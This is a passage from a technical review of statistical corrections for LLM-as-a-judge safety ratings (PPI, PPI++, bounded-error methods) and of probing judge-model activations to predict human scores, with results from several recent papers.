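The formula's denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe transcripts equally often. Dividing by a J below 1 magnifies the noise in the numerator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.094 on the biology answers of a small open model, Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.094 magnifies noise more than tenfold, and the confidence interval for J included zero, where the formula is undefined. PPI++ works better with such a judge because λ shrinks towards zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected estimate.

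Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction for every imperfect judge that beats chance, and that PPI++ is more precise still. In their simulations of 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels, the sensitivity-specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

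Their test on real data used crowd votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models. They treated a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as the scored sample and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the answers. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with sensitivity and specificity. Since a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, the widest intervals rule out very little. By the usual formula, the scored votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so even PPI++ seems to have gained nothing from these judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Using the raw verdicts would have been worse, because for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

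The older correction's one advantage is that it needs only the judge's error rates, so the scored items can contain a different mix of safe and unsafe transcripts than the pool does. PPI and PPI++ need scored items from the pool itself. But the older correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the scored items as on the pool, an assumption that can fail badly when a team reuses the correction on a new AI system.

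### Why a judge rarely does better than doubling the expert scores

The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) exceeds 2 only if ρ² exceeds one half. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for pass-or-fail scores, ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. The theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model passes. Under these conditions, no unbiased method can make 100 expert scores worth more than 200, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

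For safety ratings, a chatbot passes when its transcript is safe, so the premise holds whenever the judge makes at least as many errors as there are unsafe transcripts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are unsafe and the judge makes 20 errors. If it catches 15 of the unsafe transcripts, it misses 5. Its other 15 errors are false alarms, so only half of its 30 flags are right. For a judge that beats chance, ρ² equals J times the difference in unsafe share between flagged and unflagged transcripts, so it cannot exceed the share of flags that are right, which is one half here.

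Although this judge is 98% accurate, using it helps no more than doubling the number of expert scores would. The safer the chatbot, the more accurate the judge has to be, which makes judges less useful for measuring rare failures.

Agreement with experts is generally a poor measure of how useful a judge is. If 5% of transcripts are unsafe and a judge flags 5% at random, it agrees with the experts on about 90% of transcripts and gets the average right, but its verdicts give no information about which transcripts are unsafe. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100% and still have zero correlation with the experts. The first section's predictor, with 200 misses and 200 false alarms, was 96% accurate, but with its ρ² of 0.60, 100 expert scores would be only about as informative as 250 without the predictor.

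The gains that Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly below the limit of two. They calculated the best possible multiplier for GPT-4 as a judge of six models on MT-Bench, where expert evaluators had chosen between pairs of answers. It approached two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with fixed correct answers, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. All these models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge's accuracy compares with the judged model's, so the limit still applies to better judges if the models they judge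 improve as fast.

The same situation can reverse an uncorrected ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions and are scored against the answers of a weaker model, the judge. Suppose also that each model is right wherever the judge is right. Any other question a model answers correctly is one the judge got wrong, so the correct answer is marked as an error, and the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

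The limit of two rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges. This can happen when outputs are easier to judge than to produce, when there is enough data to train a specialised judge, or when the model is weak, and many products use weaker models because they are cheaper. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many has a limit of four. The actual gain can be smaller than the limit. For example, the 96% accurate predictor makes 0.4 times as many errors as there are unsafe transcripts, so its limit is 5, but it achieves only half that. Dividing the items into groups and sampling from each can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that, with this sampling, adding a judge still rarely improved on human labels alone by more than a factor of two for leading models.

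For ratings on a scale, rater noise limits the multiplier as well as the correlation, since ρ² cannot exceed the reliability of the ratings. With the single-rating reliability of 0.64 from the first section, even a perfect predictor could make 100 ratings only as informative as about 280. Single ratings of the AI-written interpretations discussed there were less reliable, so the maximum for them would be about 200 to 220.

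### Judges with bounded error rates

The factor of two applies to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in exchange for less variance. They start from *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the unsafe share, sensitivity and false positive rate (1 − *q*₀) that make the observed labels most probable. These labels are the paired expert and judge labels in the scored sample, plus the judge's labels in the large pool. Without further restrictions, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

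They add a constraint that keeps the two error rates within plausible ranges during the search for the best fit. To set each range, they start by treating all values of the rate as equally likely, update on the scored sample, and take the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. For a judge that caught 24 of 26 unsafe transcripts, the range for sensitivity is roughly 82% to 95%. The range narrows as experts score more transcripts.

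To see why this could help, suppose the team somehow knew the judge's error rates exactly. The multiplier would then be

1 + (*n*/*m*) × ρ²

which has no upper limit. The worse judge in the earlier example has a ρ² of 0.30, so with 1,000 verdicts and 100 expert scores the multiplier would be about 4, compared with 1.4 under PPI++. Much of the difficulty, then, lies in learning how the judge errs. But if the assumed rates are wrong, they introduce a bias that no number of further labels removes. When failures are rare, the false positive rate matters most. At an unsafe share of 5%, a small mistake in that rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity.

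In practice, the gain from the ranges was modest. On a set of toxic comments and a set of chatbot answers with human safety labels, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more expert scores would achieve. A version that estimates separate error rates for transcripts on which the judge is more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more scores. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

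The ranges come from the same expert scores that the method then fits. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, which covers only fixed values for the error rates, does not cover this reuse. The method also handles only yes-or-no labels. It looks useful for a team that wants the best single estimate from very few scores, but PPI++ is safer if the confidence interval has to be right.

### How few expert scores are enough?

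The usual intervals for PPI and PPI++ assume samples large enough for averages to follow a normal distribution, which 20 expert scores may not be. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested smaller samples in simulation and built the resulting advice into evalstats, a free Python package. The package gives no corrected statistics for fewer than 15 expert scores per condition (for example, per chatbot), and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Because 15 or 30 scores give only a rough estimate of λ, the package resamples them to estimate how much λ varies and shrinks λ accordingly. When the judge is very good, this can slightly reduce statistical power.

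Arawjo corrected nine common statistical tests in this way and simulated 2,046 scenarios for each in which no real difference existed. The corrected tests gave false positives at close to the intended rate of 5%. How much the judge then adds depends on ρ² and on the total number of items *N*, scored and unscored together:

effective number of expert scores = *m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

With 30 expert scores among 300 transcripts and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 47, a gain of 17. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. In the simulations, the effective sample size at that level averaged 1.57 times the number of expert scores and was never less than 1.36 times. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using, since the gain could be as small as 6%. For yes-or-no labels, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43.

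The correction can be needed even when AI judges agree well with human raters. Arawjo took 860 essays by English learners on four topics, each already scored by two trained raters. Those scores showed no significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.47). Six AI judges then scored the essays, and their average agreed well with the raters in a sample of 30 essays per topic (a weighted kappa of 0.66). But an ordinary test on the judges' average scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.00019). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. With hundreds of essays, biases that small can produce a false finding. The corrected test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to treat as human-scored, the corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7%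 of cases, the same rate as an analysis of the human scores alone.

In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, raw verdicts were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one condition can look like a real difference.

Perfect agreement in a small sample can also be misleading. A judge that is wrong on 5% of transcripts has a 21% chance of making no errors on 30 of them. PPI would then treat the judge as flawless and produce far too narrow an interval. For yes-or-no labels, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the scored sample of each condition, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing this.

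### Which transcripts should the experts score?

All these corrections, except the one that uses sensitivity and specificity, assume that the scored transcripts are a random sample of the pool. A team might instead give clinicians only the transcripts that the judge flagged, because those seem most worth an expert's time. The better judge from the first example flags 30% of transcripts, and 80% of its flags are correct. If clinicians score 100 flagged transcripts and find that 20 are safe, the judge's mean error appears to be 0.20 and the corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The true share is 0.26. The estimate is too low because the sample over-represents false alarms and excludes the unsafe transcripts that the judge missed.

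Experts can still score more of the doubtful transcripts, provided that the team picks transcripts at random and records each one's probability of being picked. If a flagged transcript was three times as likely to be sent to the clinicians as an unflagged one, its error should count a third as much. Without the recorded probabilities, the team can't reliably correct for the uneven selection afterwards.

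To compare several chatbots on the same prompts, Arawjo advises drawing the prompts at random and having experts score every chatbot's answer to each one. The team should also keep these scores apart from the examples it uses to improve the judge. If someone rewrites the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the 100 scored transcripts, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those 100 than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

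## How is a score read from a judge model's activations?

The corrections described so far use only an AI judge's output. A team with access to the judge's activations can also look there for information that is missing from its verdict. The basic tool is a linear probe, which the team could train on the clinicians' 100 scored transcripts as follows.

### From transcript to predicted score

The researcher first gives a frozen model each transcript, usually followed by a question such as "How safe were the chatbot's replies, from 1 to 5?" The question matters because a language model's activations reflect what it is about to write. Without the question, the last activation vector would mostly carry information about how the conversation might continue.

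The model then processes the text once, without generating any text, and the researcher saves its activations. If the model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, saving one vector per layer for all 10,000 transcripts takes about 2.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Trying different layers afterwards takes very little compute.

Researchers then choose which token and layer to read. Many use the last token, because its vector can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Others *pool* the vectors, for instance by averaging them across all tokens. A dangerous reply of 50 tokens makes up only 1% of the average over a 5,000-token transcript, so averaging is probably better for judging fluency than for detecting rare lapses.

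Early layers mostly reflect individual words, and later ones carry more of the meaning. In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that, in two models with 32 layers, scores from roughly layers 20 to 30 agreed best with human scores, and that agreement dropped at the last layer. The best layer varies between models and data sets, so researchers usually try several. They then need to test the chosen layer on separate transcripts, as they would after picking the best judges from a panel.

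The researcher can now fit the probe. Let *x*ᵢ be the vector for transcript *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be +1 if the clinicians called it unsafe and −1 if they called it safe. The probe's weights *w* and offset *b* are the values that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ ln(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*))) + λ‖*w*‖²

The first part is the *logistic loss*. If *w*·*x* + *b* is 2 for some transcript, the probe's predicted probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The transcript then adds 0.13 to the sum if the clinicians called it unsafe and 2.13 if they called it safe. The second part, the *L2 penalty*, is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. For scores on a scale, the researcher replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between predicted and actual scores, which gives *ridge regression*.

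To score a new transcript, the researcher uses the same prompt, layer and token, and applies the fitted weights.

### Why the weights need a penalty

Classifying all 100 labelled transcripts correctly doesn't show that a probe works, because it could do the same if the clinicians had chosen the labels by tossing coins. To reproduce the labels exactly, the probe needs *w*·*x*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ for every transcript, which gives 100 equations with 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution whatever the labels are, provided the points are in *general position*, meaning that there are no coincidences such as three points on one line. Even with 8,194 transcripts, a linear probe could perfectly separate coin-toss labels half the time.

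Without a penalty, the logistic loss has no minimum in this situation, because once the probe separates the labels, doubling all its weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss further. In the example above, doubling the weights reduces the loss for a correct prediction from 0.13 to 0.02, and doubling them again reduces it further. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, so adding it to the loss gives a single best solution.

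The penalty also determines which of the many separating solutions the probe learns. Small weights can separate the transcripts only along directions in which their activations differ a lot, so the probe relies mostly on those. It gives no weight to directions in which the 100 transcripts do not differ. This approach assumes that whatever the clinicians care about makes a large difference to the activations. If a safety lapse changes them only slightly, a strong penalty suppresses the signal along with the noise.

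A very large λ gives every transcript nearly the same prediction, and a very small one makes the probe fit noise. Researchers usually choose λ by *cross-validation*. For each candidate λ, they split the 100 transcripts into five groups of 20, fit the probe on four groups, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every group. They then keep the λ that predicted best.

### Weighting every possible rating

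There is a simpler way to get more out of a judge, and it needs no labels. Suppose the judge gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Its verdict is 4, the most probable rating. The *expected score* weights each rating by its probability:

3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.75

If the probabilities for another transcript are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, the verdict is again 4 but the expected score is 4.30. The expected score therefore distinguishes between transcripts with the same verdict. It uses the same probabilities as Bridge, so it does not require access to the activations.

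Judges often give two responses the same rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, where GPT-4 preferred one response in each pair. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both the same rating in 42.5%. Ratings also vary when the judge samples its output at random. Over ten runs, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. The expected score doesn't have this noise because it comes from a single calculation.

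### Reading ratings from earlier layers

A model produces its probabilities by multiplying the vector from the last layer by an output matrix. This gives each token in its vocabulary a number, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. LAGER, the method that Lai and colleagues propose, applies the same matrix to the vectors from all the other layers too. Each layer then has its own logits for the possible ratings, and LAGER adds them up:

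combined logit of a rating = Σ (weight of layer × logit of that rating at the layer)

It converts the combined logits into probabilities and takes the expected score. The researcher can weight all layers equally, which requires no labels, or tune the weights on a small set of human-scored items. A model with 32 layers has 33 weights to tune (including one for the input layer), compared with 4,097 for the probe above. The team tuned the weights once per model and used them on every benchmark.

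The benchmarks were FLASK, HelpSteer and BiGGen Bench, three sets of outputs that people had scored from 1 to 5. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with those scores.

| Judge | Verdict | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
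| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

Tuning on the labels made little difference for four of the six judges, adding at most 0.003. The labels mattered a lot for InternLM3, because equal weights did worse than the ordinary expected score. A team without any human scores couldn't have known whether its judge needed tuning.

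Combining the layers and taking the expected score also works better than doing either alone. With InternLM3 on FLASK, the verdict correlated at 0.423 with the human scores. Combining the layers and taking the most probable rating lowered the correlation to 0.373, while taking the expected score of the same combination raised it to 0.545.

These averages include runs in which the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. Reasoning raised the average correlation of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts from 0.327 to 0.446, but tuned LAGER did worse with reasoning (0.476) than without it (0.491). Lai and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the judge overconfident. If nearly all the probability falls on one rating, the expected score adds little to the verdict.

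LAGER can only use information along the output matrix's directions for rating tokens, whereas a probe can use any direction but needs more labels to find a good one.

### Probes trained to tell good answers from bad

Girrbach and colleagues compared the expected score with two alternatives. The first is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good, as in *verifiers* for mathematics and code. The second is a probe on the judge's activations just before it gives its rating. They trained the probe with the logistic loss to separate good answers from bad ones.

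The probe was trained without expert scores. One version used preferred and rejected answers from the Tülu preference data, which GPT-4 had annotated. The other treated answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad, using responses to about 260,000 prompts. The team found human votes from LMArena, Chatbot Arena's name at the time, too weak a signal to be useful. Both versions differ greatly from learning a panel's judgement from 100 transcripts.

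The next table shows how often each method ranked the preferred answer first, averaged over ten benchmarks, and its average Pearson correlation with reference ratings. For both measures, some reference labels came from people and some from GPT-4. The probe shown is the one trained on the Tülu data.

| Method | Phi-4, pairs | Qwen3 14B, pairs | Phi-4, ratings | Qwen3 14B, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
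| Written rating, 10-point prompt | 74% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Expected score | 80% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Probability of "yes" | 76% | 78% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 80% | 78% | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The expected score worked well for Phi-4 but badly for Qwen3, whose output probabilities were poorly calibrated. The probe ranked pairs well with both models. This is the best argument for probes in these results, because a probe does not depend on the model's output probabilities.

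But the probe did worse on average than written ratings at matching human scores. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, the Phi-4 probe correlated with those ratings at 0.49 and 0.33, compared with 0.44 and 0.54 for Phi-4's written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues think the logistic loss partly explains this, because it pushes predictions towards the extremes. If so, a team that wants to predict scores from 1 to 5 would probably do better to fit the probe to those scores than to a good-or-bad label.

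The averages for pairs are safer to use than the results for individual benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the Phi-4 probe is listed at 88%, the 10-point prompt at 59% and the 5-point prompt at 81%. Changing the rating scale is unlikely to add 22 percentage points on such a hard benchmark, so the columns may be in a different order for some methods. That would leave the averages unchanged.

### Comparing two answers

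Much of an activation vector reflects the topic, language and format of the prompt rather than the quality of an answer. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, remove most of this unrelated information by subtraction. They show the model two answers and complete the prompt in two ways, once with "the more helpful answer is Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They then record the vector of the final token in each of these two prompts, which together are called a *contrast pair*.

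Suppose a vector has just three numbers. The first reflects the topic, the second reflects which digit the prompt ends with, and the third reflects how well the stated choice fits the two answers. If the first answer is better, the vectors for a pair of prompts might be (7, 1, 0.8) and (7, −1, −0.8). Their difference is (0, 2, 1.6), so the topic cancels. The 2 appears in the difference for every pair, because one prompt always ends in "1" and the other in "2". To remove it, the researcher subtracts from each vector the average of all vectors with the same ending before taking differences. If each choice is better in half the pairs, the difference becomes (0, 0, 1.6) when the first answer is better and (0, 0, −1.6) when the second is.

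In the supervised version, the team fits a logistic regression to these differences, using human preferences as labels. The unsupervised version finds its direction without labels, by taking the *first principal component*, the direction in which the differences vary most. This assumes that the model's assessment is the largest source of variation left after the subtraction. The calculation doesn't show which end of the direction means "Choice 1", so someone still has to determine that, for instance with a few labelled pairs.

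On MT-Bench, where the labels were the majority votes of human raters, both versions of the probe reached an *F1 score* of roughly 0.8 and did better than prompting. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted positives that are correct and the share of actual positives that the predictor finds. Both probes need two passes through the model per comparison, as does prompting with the answers in both orders.

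The team also used three data sets on the quality of summaries and stories and three on common-sense reasoning, with models of 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The unsupervised probes beat prompting for every model but the smallest. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples often did better still, and in the Gemma 2 family they beat fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples. Human labels helped most with text quality. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the task, since a model has to learn raters' standards from the raters.

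Clinicians could supply about five thousand examples by scoring only 100 transcripts, because 100 transcripts can be paired in 4,950 ways. The team likewise turned ratings of single texts into comparisons for the text-quality data sets. However, the pairs are not independent. Each transcript appears in 99 of them, so one mistaken score affects 99 comparisons, and the pairs contain no more expert judgement than the original 100 scores.

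### Imitating a stronger model

INSPECTOR, a method from *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the clinicians' number of labels, but its labels come from another AI model. Llama-3-8B answered questions from three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the larger DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on logic, factuality, fluency and two other aspects. INSPECTOR trains probes to predict those scores from the activations of small reader models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The results show that a small model's activations can be used to predict a larger model's scores, but they don't show that INSPECTOR can predict experts' judgements.

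The small model receives the same evaluation prompt as DeepSeek-V3. At each layer, INSPECTOR pools the token vectors in several ways, such as taking their average, the last token's vector, or the highest value in each dimension. It then reduces each pooled vector to its values along 50 *principal components*, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and adds a few summary statistics. Discarding the other directions addresses the same problem as the L2 penalty, but more drastically.

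INSPECTOR next fits a logistic regression for each combination of layer and pooling method and ranks the combinations by cross-validation. It starts with the best layer and adds others from the top five only if they improve the predictions. Finally, it tries several kinds of classifier. In a comparison on one aspect of the MATH benchmark, averaging over tokens and using logistic regression worked better than the more complicated options.

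For Qwen3-1.7B on the logic of MATH answers, prompting gave an F1 of 15% for the exact score and 51% for high versus low quality. Probing raised these to 59% and 84%. Across all aspects, benchmarks and reader models, the probes reached 36–65% for the exact score and 64–96% for high versus low. Calling every answer low quality already gives 45% on these data, so the second range is less impressive than it looks. RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned as a baseline, scored between 43.6% and 46.9% on every task, so it apparently learned almost nothing.

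Li and colleagues stress that they usually needed fewer than 100 examples per score level. They used equal numbers of examples at each level, which gave 85 to 710 per task, and held out a fifth for testing. But DeepSeek-V3 had to score 7,513 answers on the GSM8K benchmark to find 17 at each level of fluency, because it gave 7,317 of them a 5. A clinical panel can't score that many answers to obtain 85 balanced examples. The fluency test set contained only 17 answers, so each one changes the accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

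How well imitating DeepSeek-V3 substitutes for predicting people depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 LLM judges with human raters on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people do, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level of agreement between people. On the one criterion with a verifiable answer, most of that gap disappeared. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a mathematician checking an arithmetic step, but a much worse one for a clinician judging whether a reply was supportive.

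### Does the judge use what a probe can decode?

Li and colleagues conclude that a small model that judges poorly may still contain the knowledge it needs to judge well. Maiya and colleagues similarly describe their probes as giving access to a model's "latent knowledge". Both results show that information about quality can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it to reach its verdict.

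Suppose one number in a judge's activations tracks the length of a reply, another tracks whether the reply guides the user to human help, and the later layers compute the verdict from length alone. A probe fitted to the clinicians' scores would put most of its weight on the second number and predict those scores well, even though that number has no effect on the verdict. The number may be there simply because the model represents many properties of any text it processes, most of which are irrelevant to the question it is answering.

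The distinction matters if a team wants to explain or fix the judge's mistakes. In this example, the judge never takes referrals into account, but a team might conclude from the probe that it recognises good referrals and fails to report them properly. Asking the judge to express its assessment more clearly would not help.

To find out which information a judge uses, researchers have to change part of its activations, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the verdict changes. Changing the first number would alter the verdict, but setting the second to zero would not. In a real model, the same information may exist in several places, so removing one copy can have no effect even if the judge relies on it. A large artificial change can also push the activations into a state that no real transcript produces, and the verdict may then change for reasons unrelated to normal judging.

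Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judge models and located the computation that determines the verdict. They found that *attribution methods*, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output, do not reliably identify the internal pathways that carry biases towards surface features.

Intervening on a judge's activations can also correct its ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses human ratings to learn a shift to a frozen judge's activations at one layer, so that the judge's rating probabilities come closer to the distribution of human ratings. Its average scores correlated better with human scores than those of the other tested methods that leave the judge's weights unchanged. The later layers evidently respond to such shifts, but the unaltered judge may reach its verdicts in some other way.

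## When do activations predict human judgement better than the model's verdict?

A probe needs extra labels and access to activations, so it is only worth using if it predicts human judgement better than the model's verdict does. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the two for 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. The probe did much better than the verdict on some benchmarks and no better on others.

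### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

Each item in these benchmarks is a pair of answers with a label for the better one. The team took each judge's verdict for one order of the answers, and also combined the verdicts for both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. It then fitted two probes to the frozen judge.

The *lens probe* applies the model's output matrix to every layer, as LAGER does, and records how strongly each layer favours one answer. A logistic regression then weights the layers, which means fitting 41 numbers for a 40-layer model. The *residual-stream probe* uses the activation vectors, reduced to 48 principal components, so it can use information that the output matrix misses. The team tested both probes by cross-validation, on held-out items from the same benchmark.

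The table gives the average accuracy over the 50 judges. Its first column shows how often a rule based only on answer length picks the right answer.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
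| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The biggest gap is on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. There, 72% of the judges did worse than chance, although the median judge got 89% of the benchmark's easy items right. Combining verdicts from both answer orders made the judges slightly less accurate, because position bias had been hiding part of their bias toward longer answers. The panel has no models with 70 billion parameters or more, and stronger judges may choose the worse answer less often.

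The probes did more than reverse bad verdicts, since reversing every verdict would give only 54.4% accuracy. Averaging the signal across all layers without using any labels gave 46.1%, so reading more layers was not enough either.

On other benchmarks, much of the apparent gain comes from asking the judge twice, once in each order. The lens probe beat the one-order verdict by 17.8 percentage points on the easy RewardBench items, but combining the verdicts from both orders gained 12.5 of those points without any labels. Across all eight benchmarks, the lens probe's average lead is 11.7 points over the one-order verdict and 6.9 points over the combined verdict. The combined verdict is the fairer comparison because both probes also need two passes through the model.

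### Has the probe only learned length?

Always choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9% of the adversarial LLMBar pairs right. A probe could have learned this rule from the labels, because activations carry information about length. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested for this in three ways.

They first removed surface features from the activations. For each number in the probe's input, they fitted a regression to predict it from nine surface features, including length, position, formatting and certain wording, then subtracted the prediction. If an input is 3.0 and the regression predicts 2.4, the probe gets 0.6. Removing the surface features lowered the residual-stream probe's accuracy from 84.6% to 68.6% and the lens probe's from 75.8% to 61.0%.

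They then shuffled the labels and fitted the probes again. A sound procedure should now score about 50%, and the residual-stream probe scored 50.7%. This shows that the 68.6% is not an artefact of fitting many weights to few items. Shuffling also breaks the link between length and label, so the test would not have detected a probe that had learned only length. The team therefore applied it to the probe whose inputs no longer contained the surface features.

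The third check used a subset of pairs balanced for length. The probe got 68.4% of these right, compared with 48.2% for the judges' combined verdicts. This check matters because the regression removes only linear effects of length, and a probe might still pick up nonlinear ones.

On LLMBar, the activations contain information about the label beyond the nine measured surface features, but that information isn't necessarily about quality. The benchmark's designers wrote or selected the bad answers to fit a pattern, which may leave other traces that the features don't capture.

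The results on RewardBench 2 are less encouraging, because most of the probes' success there probably comes from surface features. The nine surface features alone predict 98% of the benchmark's labels. After the team removed them, the remaining signal was only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels. That suggests an accuracy of roughly 59%, below the 68.4% of the judges' combined verdicts.

### The surface-confound score

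Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length-only rule the *surface-confound score*. A team can calculate it from a small labelled sample before saving any activations. Across the eight benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's lead over the one-order verdict. Only 0.5% of possible orderings of eight benchmarks would give a correlation that strong. The correlation with the probe's lead over the combined verdict, calculated from the figures in the table, is also 0.90.

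At the lower end, there is almost nothing to gain. On Chatbot Arena, JudgeBench, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the lens probe was never more than 1.4 points better than the combined verdict, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF it was slightly worse. (Mukherjee and Sitaram describe those two as having the lowest scores, but in their own table PKU-SafeRLHF is just below JudgeBench.)

Their explanation is that judges go wrong where surface features mislead them, and the probe recovers information missing from the verdict. But the correlation would look the same if the probe had learned to use length wherever length predicts the label. The controls on LLMBar show that the use of length can't fully explain the correlation on that benchmark, though the results on RewardBench 2 suggest that it explains most of the correlation there.

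The score also measures only how well length predicts the human label, so it can be high even when length doesn't mislead the judge. If people and the judge both prefer the longer answer, the score is high and the verdict is right. On the easy RewardBench items, the score is 0.77, but the combined verdict already reaches 81.5%.

The length-only rule does better than both probes on RewardBench 2. On LLMBar it beats the lens probe but not the residual-stream probe. The rule does well because length strongly predicts the better answer on these benchmarks. A rule with a single input can learn that from a few labels, whereas a probe must estimate more than 40 weights to recover length from activations that also reflect many other things. The rule would still be a poor judge, since it scores 52% on JudgeBench and could be wrong most of the time on data where the better answers are longer.

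Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest a rule of thumb, based on eight benchmarks, of reading activations when the score is above about 0.75 and using the combined verdict otherwise. A repeat run with a different random seed gave similar results, but it used the same eight benchmarks, so it didn't test whether the threshold holds on others. The score is also uncertain when the sample is small. With 100 labelled pairs, an estimate of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.83.

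### Beating human agreement on MT-Bench

The residual-stream probe's 75.6% on MT-Bench exceeds the 64.6% agreement between two humans, which is possible because both humans' labels are noisy. The human figure also gives a rough idea of where the cap is. Two raters who each pick the better answer with probability *a*, independently of each other, agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

which equals 0.646 when *a* is 0.77. A perfect predictor would match a single rater 77% of the time, so the probe's 75.6% is just under the cap.

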